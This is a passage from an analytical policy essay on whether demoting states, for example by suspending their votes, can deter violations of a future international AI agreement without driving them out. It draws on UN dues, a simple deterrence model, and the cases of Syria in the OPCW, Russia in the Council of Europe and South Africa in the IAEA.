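But there are other explanations for the payment in 2026. The $725 million is close to the American share of one year's regular budget (22 per cent of $3.45 billion, or about $760 million), so officials may have decided to pay one year's bill. They also paid more than three months before the deadline, when the UN was running out of money for salaries, and they might not have wanted it to collapse just before President Trump's speech to the Assembly. The February payment can't have had much to do with the vote, since it was too small to make a difference and the next calculation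 was more than ten months away.

The threat of losing its vote probably affected how much the United States paid, but the public evidence can't show how large the effect was. The threat did not make the country pay in full or stop it from choosing what to fund. Because Article 19 counts only the total owed, the United States could lower its debt by paying for the missions it liked and leaving the others unpaid.

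The US vote will be at risk again on 1 January 2028, in the later of the two years Chen named. He pointed out that a country this close to the threshold has to pay about a full year's dues every year to stay below it, and the United States paid far less than that in 2026.

By falling behind on its dues, the United States has also won concessions that it could not have won with its single vote in the Assembly. The UN has cut its 2026 budget by 9.2 per cent and moved more than 2,000 jobs out of expensive cities. After the dispute of 1999, the other members agreed to lower the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 per cent. The UN insists that dues are not negotiable, but when its largest contributor stops paying, it has to find the money elsewhere or make cuts. Inspectors under an AI agreement who relied on the United States or China for a fifth of their budget would be just as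 vulnerable if that country stopped paying, and taking away its vote would not replace the money for their salaries.

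## How heavy a penalty can be before the state leaves

No member has left the UN because it lost its vote over unpaid dues. But losing a vote in the General Assembly is a light penalty, and an AI agreement would have to deter violations much more tempting than paying late. A heavier penalty deters better, up to the point where the state would rather leave the agreement, which would then no longer cover its data centres.

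### The range of workable penalties

Whether a demotion can both deter cheating and keep the cheater in depends on five quantities:

- G, what the government gains by cheating;
- p, the chance that the other members detect the cheating;
- P, the penalty, meaning what the government loses by demotion;
- M, what full membership is worth to it;
- X, the value of its outside option.

A penalty P deters a state from cheating if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain G. If p is the probability of being caught, this means p × P ≥ G, or P ≥ G/p. Once caught, the state can stay as a demoted member, which is worth M − P, where M is the value of full membership, or leave, which is worth X. It stays if M − P ≥ X, or P ≤ M − X. The penalty must therefore lie between G/p and M − X.

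Suppose, with invented numbers, that M = 10, X = 4 and G = 2. The state will stay if the penalty is 6 or less. The smallest penalty that deters a violation depends on the chance of detecting it.

| Chance of detection (p) | Smallest penalty that deters (G/p) | Largest penalty the state will bear (M − X) | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 6 | 5 to 6 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 6 | only 6 |
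| 0.25 | 8 | 6 | none |

At p = 0.25, announcing a penalty of 8 would not deter the state, because it can leave and lose only 6. Its expected loss from cheating is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, less than the gain of 2, so it cheats, and it leaves if the others catch it. A penalty above M − X adds nothing to deterrence, and the inspections end when the state leaves.

Expulsion is about as heavy a penalty as the heaviest demotion a state would accept without leaving, as long as an expelled state does about as well as one that walks out. In the example, the state loses 6 either way. Demotion can therefore deter as much as expulsion, provided members can find enough rights to take away.

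The chance p has to reflect whether members are willing to punish a violation as well as whether they can detect it. *Who Is Punished?* (Donno 2010) found that regional organisations vary greatly in whether they respond at all when a member violates democratic norms, even in democratic regions. Suppose inspectors catch 80 per cent of violations but members punish only a quarter of those caught. Then p is 0.2, the penalty would have to be at least 10, and no demotion works. An automatic penalty like the one in Article 19 helps to keep p high.

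The model covers only one period, and counting later periods can change the result. Suppose a penalty of 7 lasts one year, after which the state gets all its rights back. Over two years, staying is worth 3 + 10 = 13 and leaving is worth 4 + 4 = 8, so the state stays even though the penalty is above the ceiling of 6. Members can therefore impose a heavier penalty if the state believes it will regain its rights. South Africa's white government had no such prospect, since it could regain its seat only by giving up power.

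The ceiling on the penalty can also drop over time. If a state cheated by secretly training a much more capable AI system, it might need the agreement less by the time the other members found out. If X rose from 4 to 7, the ceiling would fall to 3, below even the penalty of 4 that deters cheating at p = 0.5.

Nobody knows these values precisely. A government has good reason to exaggerate its outside option, because the others will then treat it more gently. If they dismiss its claim as a bluff and set the penalty at 5.5, the state will leave if X turns out to be 5.

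The most serious omission is a third choice, staying and obstructing. South Africa did something like this when it kept its membership but stopped paying its dues. A demoted state that remains a member but turns inspectors away formally meets the second condition, but the other members have lost most of what they wanted from it.

### What a vote is worth

Taking away a vote hurts a government only as much as it values the vote. One rough measure is how often that vote would decide the result. Suppose all 193 members of the General Assembly vote, and each of the other 192 is equally likely to vote yes or no. One vote then decides a simple majority only if the others split 96 to 96. The chance of this is

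C(192, 96) / 2^192 ≈ 0.058,

or about 6 per cent, where C(192, 96) is the number of ways to pick 96 yes votes out of 192. In a council of nine, the other eight must split 4 to 4. The chance is C(8, 4) / 2^8 = 70/256, or about 27 per cent.

The difference is far larger when a decision needs two-thirds. For one state's vote to decide the outcome in the Assembly, the other members would have to split exactly 128 to 64, which happens about once in a million votes if they vote at random. In the council the others would have to split 5 to 3, which happens about 22 per cent of the time on the same assumption.

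Because governments don't vote at random, a single vote in the Assembly is usually worth even less. In September 2026 Asher Fredman argued in a Jerusalem Post opinion article, *Should the US keep paying billions to the United Nations?*, that Washington should not pay billions to preserve one vote. He pointed to the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 mostly developing countries. If the whole bloc voted together, it could carry even a two-thirds decision, and no outsider's vote would matter. The bloc often splits, but the Assembly's votes are still rarely close, and even the disputed ruling on South Africa passed easily.

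Fredman accepted that the votes have real consequences, but objected that one American vote does little to change the results. However, the possible loss of that vote probably influenced the American payment of 2026, which suggests that the vote has value beyond its effect on the results.

Standing may explain more, because a government that loses its vote has to account for the loss to its own public and to other governments, and its rivals can bring it up whenever it criticises anyone else. Hellquist and Palestini (2020) mention in *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy* that the African Union marks members under sanctions with an asterisk on its website, which has no material effect but which few governments would want.

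States also value access to meetings. A delegate in the room can trade support on one issue for help on another, hear what the others are planning and object before a text is final. *Will Withdrawing Ties to Venezuela’s Repressive Regime Protect or Harm Human Rights?* (Miller, Vonasch and Welch, 2019) recounts that after the South American trade bloc Mercosur suspended Venezuela, the Venezuelan foreign minister tried hard to get into a meeting and failed. She called the suspension null and void, but her effort to attend suggests that Venezuela still valued its place there.

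The value of standing and access varies. A government that already expects hostility from the other members loses little standing when they demote it, and may gain some at home by defying them. Removal from a small council that makes real decisions would be a more dependable penalty, because the government would lose both access and a vote that could decide the outcome.

### How often states leave

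The upper limit, M − X, depends on how states respond to pressure from other members. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, across 534 organisations and 198 countries. They count suspension as a forced exit, although a suspended state may legally remain a member. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, they divide the total into 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions, and include the few expulsions among the suspensions. Half of the states that withdrew later returned to the same organisation, as did almost 80 per cent of those suspended.

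The second figure looks encouraging for partial demotion, because it suggests that most suspended states don't leave for good. But it misses states that left to avoid suspension. Greece's military government quit the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, in December 1969, when the other members were about to vote on suspending it. The Maldives left the Commonwealth in 2016 after a similar warning. Departures like these are withdrawals, so a return rate for suspended states leaves out some of the governments that found the penalty too heavy to accept. (Both countries eventually rejoined, Greece after its military government had fallen.)

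Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger show how a state can leave after the penalty has begun. The African Union and ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, suspended all three after military coups. In January 2025 the three left ECOWAS but stayed in the African Union. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe the exit as an attempt to save face. ECOWAS's penalty was much heavier, because it had also imposed economic sanctions and threatened to send troops into Niger, and by then the three governments had an alliance of their own to fall back on. This fits the model well, with a larger P and a larger X, but it is only one episode, and the three governments had other quarrels with ECOWAS.

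Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report a calculation that about 90 per cent of threats to withdraw are not carried out. That figure includes threats that worked, so it doesn't show how many were bluffs. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, and withdrew the announcement after winning lower costs for itself. A state facing demotion under an AI agreement could make the same kind of threat to get a lighter penalty.

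The same brief reports that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement. This is encouraging for anyone designing penalties, but it is weak evidence of how heavy they can be. An organisation may have tough rules that its members have never enforced. Organisations with strong powers also often provide more valuable benefits, so their members have more to lose by leaving. The European Union, for example, can fine its members heavily, and only one has ever left.

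States can almost always leave if they want to. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes withdrawal clauses as pervasive, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas know of no organisation that has refused to let a member leave. Most organisations require six months' to a year's notice, which gives the other members some time to negotiate.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in their book chapter *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, found that states that withdraw tend to look riskier to investors afterwards. Other states are also less likely to sign treaties with them or elect them to the Security Council. States that left economic organisations had limited material losses on average. This is partly because governments mostly leave when they have little to lose, so the average doesn't show how much a state would lose by leaving an organisation it really needs. The United States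 and China don't need to be elected to the Security Council, since both have permanent seats.

A departure can also hurt the members left behind. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), a study of 532 organisations, found that withdrawals seldom lead to an organisation's death, but that the exit of founding members can hasten it. The United States and China would probably both be founders of any serious AI agreement, so setting the penalty too high for them would do much more harm than setting it too high for most states.

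### Whether suspension changes conduct

Keeping a state in an organisation is of limited use if it continues to break the rules. The evidence comes mainly from violations of democracy and human rights, because organisations punish these most often. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) found in *The Punishment Phase* that about a third of the organisations' charters allow suspension. Almost 70 per cent of the suspensions in their later data followed what they call political backsliding, such as a coup or a seriously flawed election.

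A penalty that is heavy for a state may be light for the people who decide whether to risk it, as coups in Africa suggest. According to *Why aren’t sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* by the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, the African Union had suspended every country that had a coup since 2003 except Chad. The institute credits sanctions with success up to 2019, but a run of coups followed in the next few years even though suspension was almost certain. The likely reason is the size of the gain (G). A successful coup gives its leaders a whole country, while much of the harm from suspension falls on the country as a whole.

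A state's return also doesn't prove that it has reformed. Suspension statements usually set conditions for readmission, but Good Authority notes that organisations sometimes readmit states that haven't fully met them. The African Union suspended Guinea after the army seized power in 2021 under Mamady Doumbouya. Doumbouya won a presidential election in December 2025, and the African Union lifted the suspension the following month, as the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* describes. A table of return rates would count Guinea as a success, even though the man who led the coup is still in charge. The African Union's own charter on democracy forbids coup leaders to re-enter government, but the Institute for Security Studies' *The AU prepares to wield the stick with more rigorous sanctions* says that many have done so.

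One statistical study, *The psychological effects of state socialization* (Miller, Welch and Vonasch, 2019), finds that exclusion makes conduct worse. It covers 143 countries between 1978 and 2012, compares those that had lost at least one membership with similar countries that hadn't, and follows countries' records over the years after a loss. Respect for human rights fell in the long run by a quarter to half a standard deviation, which is a moderate change.

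Their explanation comes from psychology. People who are shut out of a group often behave worse, because they no longer get any reward for following its rules. Similarly, a state that loses a membership has less contact with the other members, and they know less about what it is doing. If this is right, it favours partial demotion over exclusion. A state that loses its vote but still attends meetings remains exposed to criticism and has a reason to care about it. South Africa had no such reason after 1974, at least in the Assembly.

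But exclusion may not have caused the result. Two countries can have the same record up to now while the president of one is planning a crackdown. That country is more likely to quarrel with an organisation and lose its membership, and its record will get worse whether or not it is excluded. Matching countries on their past records can't remove this difference, because the president's plans aren't in the data. Venezuela, which Miller and colleagues use as an example, became more repressive after its suspension, but it had already been growing more repressive for years.

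Organisations also choose whom to punish, which distorts any simple comparison between suspended states and others. Good Authority reports that they are less likely to suspend states that are rich, have oil or are allied with a regional power. Burmester and von Borzyskowski's *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations* traced how more than 90 organisations treated Russia between 2014 and 2025, with responses ranging from doing nothing to expulsion. Russia's conduct was the same in every case, so the differences had to come mostly from the organisations. The study suggests that the responses depended on what each organisation's members wanted and how much authority the organisation had.

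A convincing test would compare otherwise identical violators where one organisation narrowly voted to suspend and another narrowly voted not to. With only about a hundred suspensions since 1939, there are too few such pairs. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude more cautiously that exit alone rarely leads to deep change. For an AI agreement, violations that a government can stop without losing power may be a better comparison, but the studies include few of them.

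### Deeper agreements and escape clauses

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that many treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway, so compliance with them can be misleading evidence about whether punishment matters. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states keep most of their treaty promises even though punishment is rare, and had concluded that punishment matters little. A treaty that demands bigger changes gives its members more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

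In the worked example, suppose a more demanding agreement raises G from 2 to 4. With p = 0.5, the penalty must be at least 8, which is above the ceiling of 6. The agreement can still work if it is also worth more to its members. If M rises from 10 to 14, the ceiling rises to 10, and a penalty between 8 and 10 would work. Limits on AI development would be demanding in this sense, because the leading developers would otherwise exceed them. UN membership requires much less of most governments, as it did of South Africa.

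In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner addressed the separate problem that governments can't foresee how much pressure they will face to break a rule. An agreement that makes no allowance for such pressure may push a government into cheating or leaving. They argued for escape clauses, which let a member break a rule openly for a limited time if it accepts a penalty. World trade rules, for instance, allow a government to restrict imports temporarily when a sudden surge seriously harms a domestic industry.

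The penalty for using an escape clause also has to fall within a range. Suppose that breaking a rule is usually worth 2 to the government but is worth 7 in a crisis, with p = 0.5 and P = 5. The expected penalty for cheating is 2.5, so the government obeys in normal times and cheats in a crisis. If the agreement has an escape clause that carries a penalty c, the government will use it in a crisis instead of cheating as long as c is no more than 2.5. In normal times it will still obey if c is at least 2. A penalty between 2 and 2.5 therefore leads the government to break the rule openly in a crisis and obey it the rest of the time.

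Article 19's exemption resembles an escape clause, but a debtor gives up nothing by using it, so an expert committee has to review each request. When governments must give something up to use an escape clause, fewer make weak claims, because a government with a weak excuse will usually prefer to obey.

Escape clauses suit trade because a government that restricts imports can compensate the countries that lose sales. Compensation can't make up for a training run that might produce a dangerous AI system. An AI agreement could let a state pay to postpone an inspection, for example after a cyberattack on the site, but it couldn't sensibly let a state pay to break the central limits.

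## Whether a state stripped of rights stays under inspection

The General Assembly sends no inspectors to its members, so it has never had to find out whether a state that loses its rights will keep admitting them. Some other international bodies have faced that question. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took away Syria's vote while experts were still looking for its hidden weapons. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly took away the votes of Russia's delegates in 2014, while the European Court of Human Rights was hearing thousands of complaints against Russia. The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, dropped South Africa from its governing board in 1977, when the country was preparing to build nuclear weapons.

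None of the three states left in response to losing rights. But Syria kept a team of experts waiting for more than two years, Russia stopped paying its dues, and South Africa built its bombs at sites that inspectors had no right to enter.

### The penalties in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires each party to declare and destroy any it has. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the declarations and sends inspectors. All the parties meet in its Conference, and a 41-member Executive Council handles business between meetings.

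The drafters ruled out expulsion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, a party "shall not be deprived of its membership", presumably because expulsion would free it from inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII* gives the other parties these measures instead:

- The Executive Council can ask the state to put the problem right by a deadline. If the state misses it, the Conference can restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges until it takes the action needed to comply.
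- If a banned activity may seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures, such as limits on trade.
- In especially grave cases, the Conference takes the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

No state has a veto over these measures. When the Conference cannot agree by consensus, two-thirds of the members voting are enough.

A party can still leave the Chemical Weapons Convention under Article XVI, but it must give 90 days' notice and state which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Syria would have had less to gain from leaving than most states, because Security Council resolution 2118 of September 2013 had separately ordered it to cooperate with the OPCW and would have stayed in force.

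### Syria's suspension in 2021

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and other countries destroyed the chemicals it handed over. But chemical attacks continued, and the experts who checked Syria's declaration kept finding gaps in it.

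In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in one week of March 2017, twice with sarin and once with a chlorine cylinder dropped through the roof of a hospital. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind these attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

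On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Jakob's chapter *Allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria* in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Russia had used its veto in the Security Council in 2017 to end an earlier investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, but at the OPCW it could only vote against the suspension. The OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

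The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) lists the rights that Syria lost:

- to vote in the Conference and the Executive Council;
- to stand for election to the Council;
- to hold office in either body or in their subsidiary bodies.

The Conference took these rights away "without prejudice" to Syria's obligations. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, a commentary by Abdulghany, the head of a Syrian human rights group. Legally, this is a very clear case of partial demotion.

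Syria would get its rights back once the OPCW's Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three measures. Later that year, its representative complained that nobody could meet such terms. He was partly right, because President Bashar al-Assad's government denied ever having used chemical weapons and could not declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks without admitting to a war crime. The demand was still reasonable, since declaring weapons is the most basic duty in the Convention. But Assad was about as unlikely to meet it as South Africa's white government was to give up power for a seat in the General Assembly.

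### Visas and inspections before and after the vote

By February 2021 the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team, the experts who check what Syria declares, had held 24 rounds of consultations with Syrian officials. It proposed the next round for May. Syria did not reply until August, when it agreed to meet in October, and then refused one team member a visa. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021) notes that this expert had worked in Syria many times over the previous seven years. The OPCW would not send the team without the expert, because it held that a state has no right to choose who inspects it.

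The dispute lasted until October 2023. Syria's mission to the UN said it welcomed the team "with the exception of one individual", and complained that the OPCW cared more about that person than about the team's work. By July 2022 Syria's foreign minister had made the lead expert's absence a condition for any new round, according to a UN account of a Security Council briefing.

| | Before the vote | April 2021 to September 2023 | October 2023 to Assad's fall in December 2024 |
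|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Amended several times, still incomplete | Still incomplete | Still incomplete |
| Visas | Team admitted with its lead expert | Lead expert refused; other staff delayed | Whole team admitted |
| Full rounds of consultations | 24 in about seven years | None | 4 |
| Other access | Declared sites and a military research centre; no cooperation with the team that named the attackers | Research centre, fact-finding visits and two short visits by a smaller team | Research centre, declared sites, samples and interviews |

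The decline after April 2021 is clear, but the suspension was probably not the only cause. On 12 April, the OPCW published a report blaming Syria's air force for another chlorine attack. From 17 April, four days before the vote, Syria stopped answering requests for a visa for the officer who ran the OPCW's command post in Damascus. Syria could already expect the vote by then, since the Council had recommended action months earlier. The pandemic was also still disrupting travel. Syria may have been reacting to the accusation as much as to the penalty, and it would have had reason to obstruct a search for its hidden weapons in any case.

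Inspections did not stop altogether. Fact-finders spent almost two weeks in Syria at the end of 2021. Inspectors returned to the research centre in September 2022 and found large quantities of a chemical with both civilian and military uses. In January and April 2023 a smaller team visited sites, interviewed people and took samples, according to Jakob's *Allegations of and reactions to chemical weapon use*. Some of the April samples contained unexpected chemicals that might point to undeclared activity. The inspectors could not have learned this if Syria had left and closed its borders to them.

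Syria also kept filing its monthly reports, and did not miss a month between the 94th in September 2021 and the 127th in June 2024. Regular filing did not show that Syria was being honest. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that an attack had destroyed two chlorine cylinders, which were evidence from a deadly incident in the town of Douma in 2018. The OPCW had inspected the cylinders eight months earlier at a site 60 kilometres away, and had told Syria not to move them without its written consent. Syria never properly explained how they had got to the site of the reported attack.

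UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, recorded that Syria gave visas to the whole team in October 2023, after two and a half years of delays. Syria may have hoped to avoid a further penalty the Conference was about to consider. It also had more reason to look cooperative because Arab governments had readmitted it to the Arab League that May. But on 30 November the Conference voted by 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, to recommend that members stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment. Malaysia abstained, partly because the consultations had just resumed.

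The visits continued after the new penalty, and the team held three more rounds in 2024. In May it visited three declared sites, took eight samples and interviewed three people, according to the OPCW report sent to the Security Council with *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2024). This is the best evidence from Syria that a state can lose rights and still admit inspectors, but Assad's government mostly let them look at places it had chosen to declare.

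### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW held that all of Syria's obligations remained valid under the new government. That government had no reason to protect the old one's secrets. The OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025, and a technical team followed in March (OPCW, 2025).

By May 2026 the inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, and Syria had given them dozens of boxes of documents. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), more than 100 undeclared locations may have been involved in the programme, compared with 26 that Syria had declared. In May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Years of visits under Assad had shown that Syria's declaration was wrong but had not led inspectors to these weapons.

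The new government has filed its monthly reports less regularly. By early 2026 Syria had reached only its 138th, about ten fewer than if it had reported every month. Someone removed 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo after the government had told the OPCW about them, and the army opened an investigation. Even a willing government cannot always guarantee access, and security problems forced the inspectors to leave the country for some weeks in the spring. But the inspectors still learned far more from this government than from the old one, which filed every report.

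The members gave Syria its rights back before it had met the conditions set in 2021. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference let the Executive Council restore them "taking into account any progress made". In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, munitions and storage sites. Qatar's Foreign Ministry and DW reported that the Council restored all the suspended rights by consensus on 9 July, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other states sponsored. The members cited "a significant change in circumstances", according to Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026).

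At that point, 19 of the 26 questions that the OPCW had raised about Syria's declaration were still open. According to UNODA, the same number had been open at the end of 2024, despite a year and a half of far better access since then. The number was evidently a poor measure of cooperation, and the members had good reason not to wait for it to reach zero. But they did change the terms after the fact. Although they declared that this created no precedent, the next suspended state can still cite it.

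An Associated Press report in Newsday described the restoration as a reward for Syria's cooperation. But the prospect of that reward can't explain much of the cooperation, because Syria opened its sites more than a year before it regained its vote, when it was also seeking relief from economic sanctions and recognition from other governments. The work also continued after Syria regained its rights. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

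### Russia in the Council of Europe, 2014 to 2019

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, had 47 members when Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Governments act through its Committee of Ministers, and national parliaments send delegations to its Parliamentary Assembly. Members must accept the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights, where anyone can bring a case against a state for breaking the European Convention on Human Rights.

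In April 2014 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe took away the Russian delegation's right to vote, to sit in the Assembly's leading bodies and to observe elections. The delegates could still attend and speak, but they walked out. When the Assembly renewed the penalty in January 2015, they again chose to stay away, and from 2016 the Russian parliament did not submit credentials.

Russia's government, meanwhile, kept its full vote in the Committee of Ministers. The Court also kept its jurisdiction over Russia and delivered more than 200 judgments in Russian cases each year from 2016 to 2018. Russia usually paid compensation to individuals but was much slower to change the practices that had harmed them. In 2015 it passed a law that let its Constitutional Court declare the Strasbourg court's judgments unenforceable. It never paid the roughly €1.9 billion the Court awarded to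 shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

The work of the Council's anti-torture committee is closer to weapons inspection, because its members enter prisons and police stations and talk to detainees in private. They kept visiting Russia while its delegation was away from the Assembly, but Russia usually refused to let the committee publish its reports. In March 2019 the committee issued a public statement, its only real sanction, because Russia had failed to deal with torture in Chechnya. As in Syria, inspectors could enter the country but could not make the government act on their findings.

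In June 2017 Russia announced that it would stop paying its dues to the Council of Europe until the Council's Parliamentary Assembly restored its delegation's rights without conditions. Russia had been paying about €33 million a year, some 7 per cent of the budget. The Council's rules let the Committee of Ministers suspend a member that doesn't pay, and the Committee would usually have considered this after two years, in mid-2019. The penalty over Crimea had thus led to a second breach, and suspending Russia for that breach might have driven it out of the Council.

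### The return of 2019

The Council's Secretary General, Thorbjørn Jagland, warned that Russians would lose access to the Court if their country left. A group of Russian human rights defenders made the same argument for keeping Russia in. In May 2019 the Committee of Ministers declared that all members should be able to take part equally in both the Committee and the Assembly.

On 25 June the Assembly voted 118 to 62, with 10 abstentions, to change its rules so that a challenge to a delegation's credentials could no longer deprive its members of the right to vote, speak or be represented. The next day it accepted a new Russian delegation by 116 votes to 62, with 15 abstentions. Russia resumed paying soon afterwards. Ukraine's delegation left in protest, joined by others from Georgia, Poland and the Baltic states.

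Ukraine objected that the Assembly had given way. Russia still held Crimea, had met none of the Assembly's main demands, and had learned that withholding money worked. In pardoning Russia, the Assembly also gave up a penalty that it might want to use against other members.

Supporters of the return had some good arguments. It made little sense for Russia's parliamentarians to lose their votes over an annexation while the government that carried it out kept its own. In early 2020 the Council partly addressed this mismatch by creating a joint procedure for its two main bodies to respond to serious violations. The Assembly also elects the Court's judges, so Russia could complain that it had no part in electing the judges it answered to. And millions of people kept the right to bring cases to the Court against a government that seldom lost in its own courts.

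The objection still seems mostly right as a description of the bargain. The members dropped the penalty to keep Russia in, and Russia did nothing in return except pay its bills. Nobody can know whether it would otherwise have left in 2019. Its later conduct gives little sign that the return made it more cooperative. In February 2021 the Court told Russia to release the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from prison, and Russia refused.

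### The expulsion of 2022

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Committee of Ministers suspended Russia from both the Committee and the Assembly. This time the Council's two main bodies acted together. Russia's legal duties stayed in place, as the theory of partial demotion requires. It remained a party to the human rights convention, and the Court went on receiving cases against it.

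The suspension of Russia's rights in the Council of Europe lasted less than three weeks. On 15 March Russia gave notice that it was withdrawing, and the Parliamentary Assembly voted without opposition that Russia should no longer be a member. The Committee of Ministers ended Russia's membership on 16 March without waiting for the withdrawal to take effect.

The human rights convention bound Russia for a further six months, so the Court kept jurisdiction over events up to 16 September 2022 and can still rule on them. In July 2025 it found Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down a Malaysian airliner in 2014. But Russia had passed a law in June 2022 under which it would not carry out any judgment that took effect after 15 March. The Court can still establish facts from witnesses, documents and satellite images, but it has no means of getting Russia to open a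 prison to inspectors.

The anti-torture committee's mandate lasted longer because it rests on a separate treaty that non-members can join. In September 2025 Russia passed a law to leave that treaty too, complaining that the Council had blocked the election of a new Russian member of the committee. This may have been a pretext, since Russia had plenty of reasons to keep outsiders away from its prisons. But losing the seat gave it a respectable-sounding excuse to end inspections.

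### South Africa in the IAEA

A state can belong to the IAEA without accepting inspections of every nuclear facility it builds. The duty to admit inspectors comes from separate safeguards agreements, which may cover a single reactor or all the nuclear material in a country. South Africa had agreements for its American-supplied research reactor and, later, for its French-built power station near Cape Town. No agreement covered the enrichment plant it developed itself at Valindaba, near Pretoria.

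The IAEA's statute gives seats on its Board of Governors to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and to the most advanced member in each region not represented among them. South Africa had held the African seat on this basis since the agency began work in 1957. In June 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt instead, mainly because of apartheid. In December 1979 the agency's General Conference rejected the credentials of South Africa's delegation, five years after the UN General Assembly had excluded the country.

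South Africa stayed a member and let inspectors keep visiting the sites covered by its agreements. It also made highly enriched uranium at Valindaba and completed six nuclear weapons by the end of the 1980s. This broke no safeguards agreement, and South Africa hadn't joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from having such weapons. The inspectors could truthfully report that nothing was missing from the sites they were allowed to check.

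In 1987 the Board recommended that the General Conference suspend South Africa's rights of membership altogether. This threat led President P. W. Botha to say, just as the conference opened that September, that he was ready to discuss joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was enough for the members to postpone the decision. South Africa went on producing bombs after the postponement and took almost four more years to join the treaty.

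F. W. de Klerk stopped the programme soon after he became president in 1989. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government was preparing to negotiate with its black opponents. South Africa took its bombs apart, joined the treaty in July 1991 and accepted inspection of all its nuclear material that September. Only in March 1993 did de Klerk admit that the bombs had existed. South Africa then opened former weapons plants and production records to the IAEA, which found no sign that it had kept anything back.

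South Africa's continued membership of the IAEA probably helped a little at the end. Inspectors already knew the country's nuclear officials from the research reactor and the power station, and it did not have to apply to rejoin. But it could have signed the same agreement as a non-member. North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994, and inspectors still stayed at its main nuclear site until the end of 2002 under a deal with the United States. Access depended much more on the agreements these governments had made and on what they wanted at the time than on IAEA membership.

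### Two walkouts

The IAEA's General Conference rejected Israel's credentials in September 1982, by 41 votes to 39, over its bombing of an Iraqi reactor the year before. Israel did not leave the agency, but the United States walked out, withheld its payments and stayed away for several months. It came back in 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

The United States was paying about a quarter of the IAEA's budget, so penalizing Israel put inspections in many other states at risk. The penalty would also have given inspectors no more access in Israel, where no agreement covered the Dimona reactor, which was thought to supply the country's nuclear weapons. A penalty can therefore fail because the punished state's strongest ally leaves, even if the punished state would have accepted it.

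The General Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council in April 2022 by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Straight after the vote, Russia's delegate announced that Russia had already decided to give up its seat early, and Ukraine's ambassador replied that one does not resign after being fired.

Leaving the Council did little to harm Russia or to reduce the scrutiny it faced. The Council reviews every UN member's human rights record whether or not the state has a seat, and Russia took part in its own review in November 2023. A month earlier it had tried to win back a seat and lost to Albania and Bulgaria, so it evidently still wanted the position it had claimed to be giving up. But although Russia was willing to speak at a review in Geneva, it refused to admit the expert the Council had appointed to monitor human rights inside the country.

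### What separates staying, obstructing and leaving

No state in these cases left an organisation solely because it lost its right to vote. This is encouraging, but the cases are few, and the Assembly restored Russia's vote before it was clear whether Russia would carry out its threat to leave.

Whether a state leaves seems to depend a good deal on whether leaving would free it from the duty it dislikes. Syria would still have had to admit inspectors after leaving, because the Security Council had also ordered it to. Leaving a treaty it had joined to avoid air strikes would also have looked like a confession. Russia could end the Court's jurisdiction over its future conduct by leaving, and by March 2022 it was fighting a war that would bring thousands of new cases. It was about to lose its membership anyway, so it gave up almost nothing by leaving first.

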